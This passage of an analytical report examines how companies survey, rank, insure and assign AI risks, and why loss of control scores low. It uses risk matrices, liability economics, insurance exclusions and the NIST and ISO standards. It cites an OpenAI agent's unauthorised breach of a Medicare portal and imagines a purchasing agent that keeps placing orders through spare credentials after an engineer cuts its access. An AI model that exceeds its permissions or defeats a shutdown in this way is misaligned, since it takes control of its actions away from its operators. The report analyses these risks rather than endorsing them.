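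New options can also change the results for old ones. The shares in the table add up to an average of about 5.4 relevant risks per respondent, up from 4.9 in the previous round. For the 13 risks that appeared in both rounds, however, the average fell slightly, from 4.9 to 4.7, and eight of the 13 were chosen by a smaller share of respondents. Perhaps some respondents who would earlier have ticked reputation or privacy now thought "unintended actions" described their worry better. But the sample also changed. According to McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, the previous round covered more than 750 leaders in 38 countries, so a drop of a few points may just mean that different people answered.

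A survey by the accounting and advisory firm BDO shows how much depends on such choices. For BDO's *Global Risk Landscape 2026* (2026), 500 senior executives answered questions in December 2025 and January 2026. The size and dates are practically the same as McKinsey's, but the top five AI risks came out quite differently:

| Rank | BDO | McKinsey |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data privacy (61%) | Inaccuracy (74%) |
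| 2 | Compliance challenges (51%) | Cybersecurity (72%) |
| 3 | Cybersecurity (50%) | Regulatory compliance (63%) |
| 4 | Integration challenges (47%) | Personal privacy (54%) |
| 5 | Inaccurate predictions (44%) | Intellectual property infringement (51%) |

Inaccuracy ranks first in McKinsey's survey but fifth in BDO's. BDO's phrase, "inaccurate predictions", is narrower than "inaccuracy" and may make respondents think of a sales forecast more than a chatbot that makes things up. BDO's respondents were also top executives, while McKinsey looked for people who work on AI. Nearly half of BDO's executives named "integration challenges", which was not among McKinsey's options. So the common claim that executives worry most about inaccuracy is true of McKinsey's respondents and list of options, but may not apply much beyond them.

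Inaccuracy's position on McKinsey's lists has been fairly stable. FM magazine's *Investing in generative AI is a balance between risk and reward* reports figures from an earlier McKinsey survey on generative AI, in which inaccuracy led with 56%, followed by cybersecurity (53%), intellectual property infringement (46%) and regulatory compliance (45%). Only 32% of respondents said they were working to mitigate inaccuracy, compared with 71% in the latest round. The two surveys had different respondents, and specialists in AI governance are more likely than others to know of mitigation work, but a difference that large probably reflects some real progress.

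### The larger McKinsey survey

McKinsey also runs a broader annual survey of how companies use AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports answers that 1,719 people gave between 4 May and 8 June 2026. Respondents ranged from chief executives to employees who manage nobody, so the results don't reflect executive opinion alone.

The survey again lists 15 risks, and loss of control is still not among them. "Unauthorized or unintended action" has replaced "autonomous/unintended system actions", which removes the confusion about autonomy. Cybersecurity is now two options, AI-driven social engineering (tricking people into giving away money or passwords) and AI-driven exploitation of technical vulnerabilities. Splitting a risk can lower its ranking even if nobody's opinion has changed, because people who would have ticked the single option may now tick only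 one of the two.

The Medicare breach shows an ambiguity in the survey's new list of options. For OpenAI, the breach was an unauthorised and unintended action by its own agent, while for Services Australia it was an AI system exploiting a technical vulnerability in a government website. The two organisations could have ticked different boxes for the same event, and neither box would have recorded whether anyone could have stopped the agent. The survey closed 11 days before the breach, so no respondent had this case in mind.

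Tinkoff and colleagues asked which risks organisations were working to mitigate, but not which risks respondents considered relevant, so nobody can calculate a mitigation gap. The main finding is that "high performers" were much more likely than other respondents to report work on unauthorised or unintended actions, and on AI-driven exploitation of vulnerabilities. A high performer is a respondent who attributes at least 5% of the organisation's operating profit to AI and describes AI's value as significant.

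This may mean that careful companies earn more from AI, or equally that companies using more agents have more unintended actions to deal with. The second reading is plausible because high performers were more than three times as likely as others to use agents at scale in most business functions the survey covered. Only 92 respondents were high performers, compared with 1,429 who were not, and they judged their own success.

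The result suggests that executives worry more about risks their companies have been exposed to. If so, unintended actions should rise in the rankings as the use of agents spreads. The share of large organisations (over $1 billion in annual revenue) that use agents at scale rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22%. Concern about loss of control is less certain to grow in the same way, because a company can use agents for years and deal with dozens of small failures without ever seeing an agent it could not switch off.

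### AI among a company's other risks

The surveys so far asked only about AI risks. A survey that also covers executives' other concerns, such as recessions, suppliers and staff shortages, gives a better idea of how much attention AI gets. NC State University's *Executive Perspectives on Top Risks and Opportunities* (2026), produced with the consultancy Protiviti, is based on answers from 1,540 directors and senior executives in September and October 2025. They rated 28 risks for the next two to three years on a scale from 1 ("no impact at all") to 5 ("extensive impact"). Cyber threats came first with an average of 3.39, risks from third parties such as suppliers came second with 3.16, and AI came sixth.

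In the next edition of Protiviti's *Executive Perspectives on Top Risks and Opportunities*, which surveyed 1,330 directors and executives in June and July 2026, "emerging risks from implementing AI" rose four places to second, behind cyber threats. The rise is notable, but ranks can exaggerate changes in opinion. In the 2025 survey, the risks ranked third, fourth and fifth were only about a hundredth of a point apart, so a very small change could have reordered them.

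The word "implementing" suggests that the executives were rating risks from their company's own AI projects, which may cost too much, break something or leave staff unprepared. Their stated priorities for AI fit that reading: 44% chose preparing the workforce to use it, 42% integrating it with existing systems, and 38% governance. An executive who fears that society could lose control of AI would have to express this as a problem with implementation. The survey shows that AI has become a leading concern for boards, but they appear to be worried mainly about making it work.

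The answers are similar over a longer period. NC State University also offered respondents 12 broad themes for the next ten years, a period over which many researchers consider loss of control a serious possibility. Customers and competition came first with 42%, then security and privacy with 40% and "AI deployments" with 39%. AI again appears in the list as something that the company deploys.

Answers also depend on the respondent's job. 81% of board members saw significant opportunities to increase revenue, but only 62% of chief risk officers did. Risk officers are employed to look for problems, which very likely affects how they rate AI. Of the 1,540 respondents, 314 were chief financial officers and only 62 were chief executives, so the overall results reflect the views of finance chiefs much more than those of chief executives.

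The World Economic Forum found a similar division in its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, published in January with the consultancy Accenture. Chief executives ranked fraud and phishing as their main cyber concern and vulnerabilities in AI systems second. Chief information security officers put ransomware first and supply chain disruption second, and AI was not in their top three. These rankings roughly fit their jobs, since a chief executive has to explain money lost to fraud and a security chief has to get systems running again after a ransomware attack.

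The Forum also asked what worried respondents about generative AI in particular. Data leaks came first with 34%, followed by the growing abilities of attackers with 29%. Both are conventional security problems, which involve protecting secrets or keeping attackers out. A system that goes wrong without any attacker, as the Medicare agent apparently did, does not fit well in either category.

### Asking about humanity instead of the company

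Executives can answer very differently when asked about the world rather than their company. In June 2023 the Yale School of Management polled 119 chief executives in connection with its CEO Summit. Eight per cent said AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five years and another 34% said within ten, for the combined 42% that made headlines. The other 58% said that it could never happen and that they were not worried.

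These numbers can't be compared directly with surveys in which 7% of respondents call physical safety a relevant AI risk, because the questions differ in nearly every respect. Yale asked about risks to humanity, while McKinsey asked about risks to organisations that use AI. "Has the potential to" also covers very low probabilities, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could honestly agree, as could someone who puts it at one in two. Yale's respondents had also been reading about extinction in the news, because the statement by AI researchers and executives calling its prevention a global priority had appeared two weeks before.

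The poll's results may also depend on how the questions were worded. In one question, 58% of the chief executives said that AI could never destroy humanity. In another, 58% said that talk of a potential AI catastrophe was not overstated, while 42% said it was. The two 58% groups add up to 116%, so at least 16% of the respondents must have given both answers. They may have understood "catastrophe" as something less than extinction, or they may have answered quickly.

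With 119 respondents, the poll would have a margin of error of about 9 points even if the sample were random, and executives who attend a Yale event are not a random sample. Yale also conducted it more than three years ago, when companies had barely begun to use agents, so it is best treated as historical evidence. It still shows that executives who rank a danger low on a company's list do not necessarily think it imaginary. A chief executive can believe that AI might end civilisation and still tick "inaccuracy" on a form about the company, because inaccuracy is the problem the company can act on immediately.

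Surveys of company risks therefore also cannot settle whether executives underrate loss of control. To find out, a researcher would have to ask the same people how likely they think it is, whether they consider it relevant to their company, who they think should prevent it, and what they have done about it. The existing surveys would not distinguish an executive who thinks the risk is real but leaves it to developers and governments from one who has never heard of it, because neither would name it.

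### How to read the next survey

Consultancies and professional bodies publish new surveys of AI risk almost every month, usually with a striking headline. The accountancy bodies AICPA and CIMA, for example, conducted one with NC State University. Their press release, *Global Survey Reveals Growing AI Adoption Gap* (2026), states that "most organizations remain unprepared for AI's operational and risk implications". Five checks help readers judge such claims.

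1. Find out who answered. AICPA and CIMA's *Executive insights on AI opportunities and risks* (2026) gives a sample of 1,735 executives from around the world. That is large, but size does not correct for a lopsided selection. If most of them were finance chiefs, for example, the results would say little about what engineers know of the company's AI agents. For any finding about a subgroup, look for the number of people in it, which may be a few dozen.

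2. Ask what the sponsor sells. Accountants advise companies on risk and internal controls, so a finding that most companies are unprepared is convenient for them. Consultancies such as McKinsey, BDO and Protiviti have a similar interest. This doesn't make the results false, and the sponsors often have better access to executives than anyone else. It is a reason to trust the full tables more than the summary, and to be wary of advice that follows a little too smoothly from the data.

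3. Read the exact question. "Unprepared" could mean that executives rated their own company poorly, or that the researchers scored the companies against a standard of their own. The same care applies to "relevant", "top risk" and "mitigating". If the sponsor doesn't publish the question, the percentage is hard to interpret. Stanford HAI describes the sample and weighting of McKinsey's 2025 *State of AI* survey in an appendix, but gives neither the sample details nor the question wording for the survey on AI trust.

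4. Look at the whole menu, including the options that hardly anyone chose. Check whether the sponsor added, merged or split any since the last round, and whether respondents could write in an answer. For loss of control, look for an option that mentions being unable to stop or correct a system. If there is none, the survey has no result on the subject, and a high score for "unintended action" is not a substitute.

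5. Use the date when people answered, which can be months before publication. The accountancy bodies released their study in February 2026, but the executives had answered in the autumn of 2025. That was before OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, and nearly a year before the public heard about it. Where a sponsor reports a change since the last survey, check whether the same people answered both times. Tinkoff and colleagues did this for their findings on jobs, by looking separately at the 552 people who had answered in both years, and found the same pattern as in the full sample.

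## Ranking the risks: why unlikely catastrophes score low

A company that has listed its risks still has to decide which to deal with first. Many companies do this with a five-by-five risk matrix, multiplying each risk's likelihood score by its impact score and working down from the highest result. The scores need definitions, or two people will mean different things by a "3". An online retailer might use these invented ones:

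| Score | Likelihood in a year | Loss to the company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | Under $100,000 |
| 2 | 1–5% | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 3 | 5–20% | $1 million to $10 million |
| 4 | 20–50% | $10 million to $50 million |
| 5 | Over 50% | Over $50 million |

Suppose the retailer scores three AI risks:

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak through an AI tool | 4 | 3 | 12 |
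| Regulatory fine over the use of AI | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Loss of control | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Loss of control comes last, even though it has the highest possible score for impact. The staff applied the method correctly. A risk with a likelihood of 1 can never score more than 5 overall, so it ranks below any risk that scores 2 on one scale and 3 on the other, however severe its impact.

### The same risks in money

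The ranking changes if the retailer multiplies actual probabilities by actual losses. The result is the expected annual loss, the average loss per year over a very long time. The figures below are illustrative, and the 0.1% chance of a catastrophe is a pure guess. The catastrophe would cost society $20 billion, but the retailer can lose at most the $500 million it is worth.

| Risk | Chance per year | Loss to the company | Company's expected annual loss | Society's expected annual loss |
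|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak | 30% | $4 million | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Regulatory fine | 10% | $3 million | $0.3 million | About zero, since a fine only moves money |
| Loss of control | 0.1% | $500 million | $0.5 million | $20 million |

In the retailer's own accounts, loss of control now ranks above the fine but still below the data leak. For society, it ranks first by a wide margin. The matrix therefore causes only part of the low ranking. The rest arises because the retailer's accounts leave out the $19.5 billion it would never pay.

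Some of these assumptions matter much more than others. Changing one at a time, the retailer itself would rank loss of control first if:

- the chance of a catastrophe were above 0.24% a year
- the company were worth more than $1.2 billion
- the chance of a data leak were below 12.5% a year
- a data leak cost less than about $1.7 million.

The size of the catastrophe is not on this list because, once the harm exceeds $500 million, the company's expected loss is the same whether society loses $20 billion or $20 trillion. Society's ranking is harder to change. Loss of control stays first unless its annual probability falls below 0.006%, about one in 17,000, or its cost falls below $1.2 billion.

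### Coarse scales

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) is the standard critique of the method. It shows mathematically that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. They can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, which Cox calls range compression. On the retailer's scale, losses of $51 million and $20 billion both score 5, and probabilities of 0.9% and 0.0001% both score 1.

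A matrix can also put a smaller risk above a larger one. If the retailer had a 2% chance of losing $1.5 million, it would score that risk 2 × 3 = 6, one point above loss of control, although the expected loss is only $30,000 a year. Cox found that a matrix can do worse than ranking at random when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. AI risks in companies seem to fit this pattern fairly well, since chatbots make small mistakes every day and nobody has yet recorded a lasting loss of control.

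Practitioners who defend the matrix value it mostly for organising meetings. Talbot (2018) argues that it gets people talking, keeps a workshop focused and presents complex information concisely, and that the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. He also accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. This defence is fair for comparing a data leak with a fine, but weaker for catastrophes, because people in the meeting may see a score of 5 and move on without discussing it.

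### Losses the company does not pay

A better scale would not correct for losses that other people bear. The law may never require the company to pay for them, for instance because victims cannot prove which company's system hurt them. Or the company may be fully liable but unable to pay, which lawyers call being judgment-proof.

The economist Steven Shavell worked out what this does to safety. An injurer with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, as Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, puts it. Let *x* be spending on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident at that level of care, *L* the harm, and *y* the company's assets. Society is best off when the company minimises

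*x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*

but a company that must pay for any harm it causes, and cares only about its average result, will minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *y*

If *y* is much smaller than *L*, the company spends too little on care. Suppose a safeguard would halve the retailer's 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Society would gain $10 million a year on average, but the retailer would gain only $250,000, so it would not pay $400,000 a year for the safeguard.

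Shavell shows that the problem is less severe under negligence, where a company pays only if it took too little care. If courts treated the safeguard as part of proper care, buying it would remove the retailer's entire expected liability of $500,000, so it would be worth buying at $400,000. At $1 million, the retailer would refuse under either rule, even though society would gain ten times the cost.

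Weil applied this reasoning to AI developers in his 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. In *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, published in Noema, he imagines a system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the company would have no financial reason to avoid causing even more harm.

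Weil's remedy is to make companies pay earlier. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have become a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. A breach like the one at the Medicare portal might qualify if a court decided it was a near miss for something much worse. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that such harms may be hard to find and that courts and juries would have to estimate how closely each one relates to the catastrophe. In a post for LawAI, Weil accepts that liability works badly for risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots.

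### Short plans and missing records

A short planning period can push loss of control down the list if that risk is growing. If every probability stays the same from year to year, ten-year totals rank the risks much as one-year totals do. But suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.01% this year and doubles annually. It adds up to 0.07% over three years and about 10% over ten, so a company that plans three years ahead would miss nearly all of the ten-year risk. NC State University's survey used a similar period, which suggests that planning about three years ahead is quite normal.

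Discounting has a similar effect. At a rate of 10% a year, a company counts a $500 million loss ten years from now as about $193 million today. Managers who expect to have changed jobs by then may give it even less weight.

The lack of past cases is a further problem, because having seen no catastrophes puts only a loose upper limit on their probability. By the statistical "rule of three", after *n* independent trials without an event, we can be 95% confident that the chance per trial is below about 3/*n*. If 1,000 companies used AI agents for three years (3,000 company-years) without a catastrophe, the annual chance per company could still be as high as 0.1%. Lowering that limit to 0.006%, where society's ranking changes, would take 50,000 company-years without a catastrophe.

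Even that calculation is too generous, because companies that all use the same few models are not independent trials, and developers replace models so often that three years without an incident on old ones are weak evidence about new ones. Without data, a workshop will probably enter a 1 for likelihood, which means "under 1%". That is different from "we have no idea", an answer the matrix doesn't allow.

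### Is a deployer right to rank loss of control low?

For most deployers, a low ranking is probably defensible. The retailer can't inspect or change how its supplier trained the model, and it is one customer among thousands. The 0.1% chance used above, that a catastrophe would start with this one retailer, is surely too high. If 0.1% were instead the combined chance for 10,000 similar companies, each company's share of society's expected loss would be $2,000 a year, and the expected loss to its own accounts would be $50. The data leak, by contrast, costs the retailer an average of $1.2 million a year and hurts actual customers, and the retailer's staff know how to prevent it.

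The supplier also has the engineers, the test results and the power to withdraw a model, so it seems reasonable to expect the supplier to deal with the problem. The available loss data are consistent with this view. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, which found that companies that merely use AI hardly appear in them so far.

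One reply is that the supplier would have to pay little if it failed in its duty. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank. Other developers offer comparable terms. They protect customers against intellectual property claims, but not claims for injury, discrimination or the independent actions of an AI system. A retailer that pays $200,000 a year for a model and loses $4 million because of it could recover at most $200,000. This is a good reason not to rely on the supplier for compensation, but it applies to ordinary losses as much as to catastrophes.

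A more serious reply is that small risks add up when every company reasons this way. A risk of $2,000 a year may be too small for one company to discuss, but across 10,000 companies it comes to $20 million a year. No single deployer can fix that, so the main responsibility has to lie with developers and governments. Still, the precautions a deployer can take often cost little, and permission limits and a working off switch also prevent everyday mistakes.

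The argument from small influence also applies only to catastrophes that the retailer might cause. A model could fail at thousands of companies at once, and the retailer is much more likely to be harmed by such a failure than to cause it. It cannot prevent the failure, but it can plan how to take orders for a week without AI.

A deployer can therefore reasonably spend far more on data leaks than on loss of control. Leaving loss of control off the risk register is harder to justify, because then nobody will check whether the cheap measures are in place. This defence hardly applies to a developer, which trains the model and decides whether to release it.

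### Other ways to rank

A company that distrusts its matrix can add a severity limit, a rule that applies however unlikely the harm is. The retailer might send every risk with an impact of 5 to the board, or require human approval before an agent takes any action that could cost more than $50 million. These rules don't require a probability estimate, but almost any activity could conceivably lead to a disaster, so someone still has to judge roughly which disasters are likely enough to consider. Developers' capability thresholds follow a similar logic.

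In scenario exercises, staff work through what would happen in a given situation instead of scoring the risk. Wolters Kluwer, an information and software company, recommends that staff map possible accidents, identify the critical controls and check that they are reliable, rather than debate whether a probability is a 3 or a 4. The retailer could rehearse a night on which its purchasing agent keeps placing orders after an engineer has cut off its access. Staff might discover that the agent has a second set of credentials, or that only one person knows how to revoke them. Such an exercise reveals weaknesses that a matrix would not, but only in scenarios that someone thought of, and it does not show how much to spend.

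Organisations can use expert elicitation to estimate the missing probability. An organiser asks several specialists for estimates and ranges, lets them compare reasons, and combines their answers. The result can depend on how the organiser combines them. Suppose five experts put the annual chance of a catastrophe at one in 100,000, one in 10,000, one in 1,000, one in 100 and one in 10. The median is 0.1%, which gives the retailer its original expected loss of $0.5 million. The mean is 2.2%, which raises the expected loss to about $11 million and moves loss of control to the top of the retailer's list.

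With so much disagreement, a single number is misleading whichever method produced it. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing scores with ranges of values and probability distributions to keep the uncertainty visible. In the example, a manager would see that the experts' estimates of society's expected loss run from $200,000 to $2 billion a year. That range doesn't determine the budget, but it shows the manager how much the experts disagree, which a score of 5 would hide.

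### What insurers will cover

An insurer has to turn a risk score into a price, and it loses money if that price is too low. How insurers treat extreme AI losses is therefore useful evidence on whether anyone can quantify them.

Many American insurers have been preparing to exclude AI altogether. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for the US market, published a set of exclusions for generative AI in July 2025. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes the three main versions:

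| Form | Claims it excludes if they arise from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products or completed work |

By 31 July 2026, insurers had made 4,078 state-level filings to use such exclusions, and 2,369 were in force, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). There had been none a year earlier. The count comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance and may benefit if businesses worry about gaps in their cover. By April 2026, state regulators had approved over 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage, according to a news report cited by CSIS.

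A filing gives an insurer permission to use an exclusion, but some insurers may never use theirs. AIG has said it has no current plans to use the one it filed. An insurance lawyer told Jergler that nobody would know how widely insurers were applying the exclusions until policies came up for renewal. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most policies still do not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers have instead written AI cover explicitly into their policies.

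These exclusions are poor evidence about catastrophes in particular. The broadest ISO form would apply to a builder who used AI for one cost estimate and faced an injury claim as a result. Insurers are mainly reacting to rapid growth in lawsuits, most of which are unrelated to loss of control.

Their reasons for finding AI hard to price are more relevant. The Geneva Association (2025), a think tank funded by the insurance industry, assessed generative AI against nine traditional criteria for an insurable risk. It stresses that such ratings are subjective. Three criteria came out worst:

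- **Maximum possible loss.** Insurance works by pooling losses that mostly happen independently. A fault in one widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once.
- **Average loss.** CSIS compares the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Such a wide range gives an insurer no typical claim to base a premium on.
- **Unequal information.** An insurer can't easily check how a customer uses AI, so the riskiest customers may be the keenest to buy cover, and customers may become careless once they have it.

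Loss of control would raise the same difficulties in a more extreme form. At a 0.1% annual chance, full cover for a $20 billion catastrophe would cost the retailer at least $20 million a year. If the true chance could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, the fair price could be from $2 million to $200 million. The retailer would not want to buy the cover in any case, because 97.5% of the premium would pay for losses that it could otherwise leave to the victims. Shavell predicted this reluctance in 1986.

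Insurers do sell cover for smaller AI losses. CSIS reports that the insurer CFC added AI to seven product lines in June 2026, and that Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool after evaluating the tool. The evaluation addresses the problem of unequal information for that one tool. Such specialist policies pay out at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, which would be more than enough to cover the retailer's data leak.

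Developers can get more cover, but far too little for a catastrophe. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, or 1.5% of $20 billion. In its filing to go public in October 2026, Anthropic warns that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Its insurance did not even cover all of the copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

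Insurers may be able to cover more than they have so far. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) estimates that they could feasibly cover all or most of about $20 billion in damages from a frontier developer. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes requiring developers to buy such cover, under a scheme modelled on nuclear power insurance, with a legal limit on liability. Yoshua Bengio has called for something similar. CSIS replies that nuclear insurance covers roughly a hundred American reactors in known places under one regulator, whereas companies everywhere run AI models. The comparison works better for the few frontier developers.

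Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to strengthen the incentive to reduce risk when insurers can observe a customer's care, and to weaken it when they cannot. Governments could cover losses beyond private insurers' capacity, as the United States has promised to do for terrorism since 2002. But *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* notes that even governments could not be made to pay for a catastrophe that threatens human existence.

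## Assigning the risks: owners, standards and boards

Once a company has ranked its AI risks, it has to assign them owners. Most go to departments that existed long before AI, which handle them much like the rest of their work. Security teams count intrusions and track how long containment takes, compliance officers track audit findings and deadlines, and lawyers track claims. So a manager who describes an AI agent's mistake as a security incident also chooses, perhaps unintentionally, what the company will measure afterwards.

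Suppose the retailer's purchasing agent keeps placing orders after an engineer cuts off its access, because it has a second set of credentials. The security team looks for an intruder, finds none and closes the case. The compliance officer finds no breach of the law. The finance department cancels most of the orders and records a loss of $9,000. Everyone has done their job properly, but nobody has recorded that an engineer tried to stop an agent and failed, which is what someone worried about loss of control would most want to know.

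Some AI companies have pointed out this gap. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, asked for comments on how to secure AI agents. In their replies, summarised in Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Microsoft both said that the federal government's definitions of a security incident do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm.

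NIST has since moved further towards treating advanced AI as a security matter. *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), a NIST bulletin from October, introduces draft guidance that lists "super intelligence" as one field of technology risk alongside privacy, supply chains and connected devices. The draft makes cybersecurity governance central to managing them all. It also encourages organisations to express these risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other risks. Managing AI risk through cybersecurity has advantages, since security teams usually have staff, money and access to senior managers. But a company that counts only its own losses would record the $20 billion catastrophe from the previous section as a loss of $500 million.

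### Who owns AI risk

Stanford HAI and McKinsey asked survey respondents which business function had primary responsibility for AI governance. The table shows the results Stanford HAI published, except for two categories of about 1% each. The last column gives typical examples of what each function measures and is not based on the survey.

| Function | 2024 | 2025 | What it typically measures |
|---|---|---|---|
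| Information security | 21% | 21% | Intrusions, unpatched weaknesses |
| Risk and compliance | 13% | 19% | Audit findings, missed deadlines |
| AI-specific governance roles | 14% | 17% | AI systems listed and reviewed |
| Data and analytics | 17% | 13% | Accuracy, data quality |
| Engineering | 10% | 8% | Faults, time out of service |
| Legal | 7% | 6% | Claims, contract terms |
| Internal audit or ethics | 4% | 5% | Whether controls work as described |
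| No function | 9% | 5% | Nothing in particular |

Stanford HAI's summary states that AI-specific governance roles "grew 17%" in 2025, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) repeats the figure in *A view from DC*. But in the underlying chart, the share of organisations that give such roles primary responsibility rose by only 3 points, from 14% to 17%. With about 750 respondents in the first round and 500 in the second, that rise could easily be chance. The rise from 13% to 19% for risk and compliance is harder to attribute to chance.

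The clearest trend is towards assigning AI risks to compliance teams. These teams are good at making sure that someone reviews each system and signs off on it, but they probably check whether anyone could stop the system only if a rule requires them to.

In April 2026, Morgan Stanley surveyed 200 executives involved in AI governance as part of a larger survey on sustainability. *How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI* (2026) reports that they most often worked in strategy (26%), marketing and communications (20%) and business development and sales (17%). The question was about where these executives work, so the answers can't be compared directly with Stanford HAI's. They do suggest that some companies leave AI governance partly to executives whose main job is marketing or sales.

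Just under half of Morgan Stanley's respondents said their company had fully allocated responsibility for AI, and another 45% said the work was in progress. Only 41% said their company had a complete inventory of its AI models with an owner for each. The other companies may have agents that nobody in particular is responsible for switching off.

### The rules that companies follow

Stanford HAI also reports which rules influence companies' decisions on responsible AI. Respondents could name several, and the survey included the two technical standards as options for the first time in 2025.

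| Rule or standard | 2024 | 2025 | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | 65% | 60% | Binding EU law on personal data |
| EU AI Act | 41% | 43% | Binding EU law on AI |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | – | 36% | Voluntary international standard |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | – | 33% | Voluntary US guidance |
| US executive order on AI | 19% | 21% | Presidential instructions |
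| OECD AI Principles | 21% | 16% | Non-binding international principles |
| None | 17% | 12% | |

The most influential rule covers personal data, which helps explain why privacy ranks so high on companies' lists. Loss of control appears in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, but that code is for developers. Most deployers are most likely to encounter it in the two voluntary standards, because these cover AI risk in general.

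NIST's framework may be more widespread, at least in the United States, than the 33% in Stanford HAI's global sample suggests. *AI Governance* (Morrison, 2026) reports a survey of 130 executives, largely from US public companies, by the Conference Board, a business research group. Of those executives, 70% said their company aligned its AI governance with the framework. But companies can easily claim to "align with" guidance that lets them choose which parts to use.

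### What the NIST framework requires

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) describes 72 outcomes under four headings. A company that wanted to follow all of it would proceed roughly like this:

1. Govern. Executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. Managers write down who does what, keep an inventory of AI systems and plan for failures in systems they buy from others.
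2. Map. Staff describe what each system is for, where it will operate and how people will oversee it. They decide how much risk the company will tolerate, and estimate the likelihood and size of the system's effects on individuals, organisations and society.
3. Measure. They choose tests, starting with the most significant risks, and check that the system can fail safely. They also document any risk that they cannot measure.
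4. Manage. They decide whether to go ahead, then rank the risks by impact, likelihood and available resources. For each serious risk they choose whether to reduce it, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. Somebody must also have the means and the responsibility to deactivate a system that behaves in ways inconsistent with its intended use.

None of the 72 outcomes in NIST's framework mentions loss of control, but several would help a company that was already thinking about it. The framework covers harm to society, so a risk assessor who follows it can't ignore a catastrophe merely because the company would not pay for the damage. NIST also warns that being unable to measure a risk does not make it high or low, which is better advice than entering a 1 for likelihood when nobody has any data. It recommends halting development and deployment where "catastrophic risks are present" until people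 can manage them sufficiently.

Other parts of the framework make companies less likely to list loss of control. Staff are supposed to estimate likelihood from sources such as expected use, past uses of similar systems and public incident reports, and no report yet describes a lasting loss of control. The company then chooses its own risk tolerance, because NIST declines to set one. The advice to halt applies only after somebody has judged that a catastrophic risk is present, which is unlikely if nobody raised it during mapping.

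The retailer could therefore follow the whole framework carefully and never discuss loss of control. The framework is more useful for taking practical precautions than for deciding which risks to worry about. Following it would still give the retailer an inventory, a named owner and a way to deactivate its purchasing agent, and thoroughly testing the deactivation might reveal the second set of credentials.

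In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which lists 12 risks, including invented facts, privacy, and help with chemical or biological weapons, but not loss of control. In the profile, which Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance* reprints in part, NIST distinguishes risks that researchers have "empirically demonstrated in similar contexts" from more speculative ones, and it leaves out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. That was reasonable in 2024. Since then the Medicare breach has provided evidence of unauthorised behaviour outside the laboratory, though not of a failure to regain control.

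In December 2026 NIST released a draft successor to the framework for public comment, called the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where SI stands for "super intelligence" (NIST, 2026). It keeps the framework's four headings. Earlier that year NIST began a profile for operators of critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. Those operators have a particular reason to plan for loss of control, because they may be unable to shut a system down safely.

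### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard that two international bodies, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, published in 2023. It covers the management system around AI, meaning the policies, roles and regular checks, and sets no performance level that a model must reach. Unlike with NIST's framework, an outside auditor can certify that a company meets it. The company has to:

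1. define which of its AI activities the system covers, and whose interests they affect
2. have top management adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities
3. assess its AI risks against criteria it has chosen, and separately assess what its AI systems could do to individuals, groups and societies
4. choose controls, compare them with 38 reference controls in an annex, and justify any it leaves out
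5. provide trained staff, resources and documents, and carry out the plan
6. monitor the results, run internal audits and have management review them
7. correct any failures to meet the requirements, and repeat the cycle.

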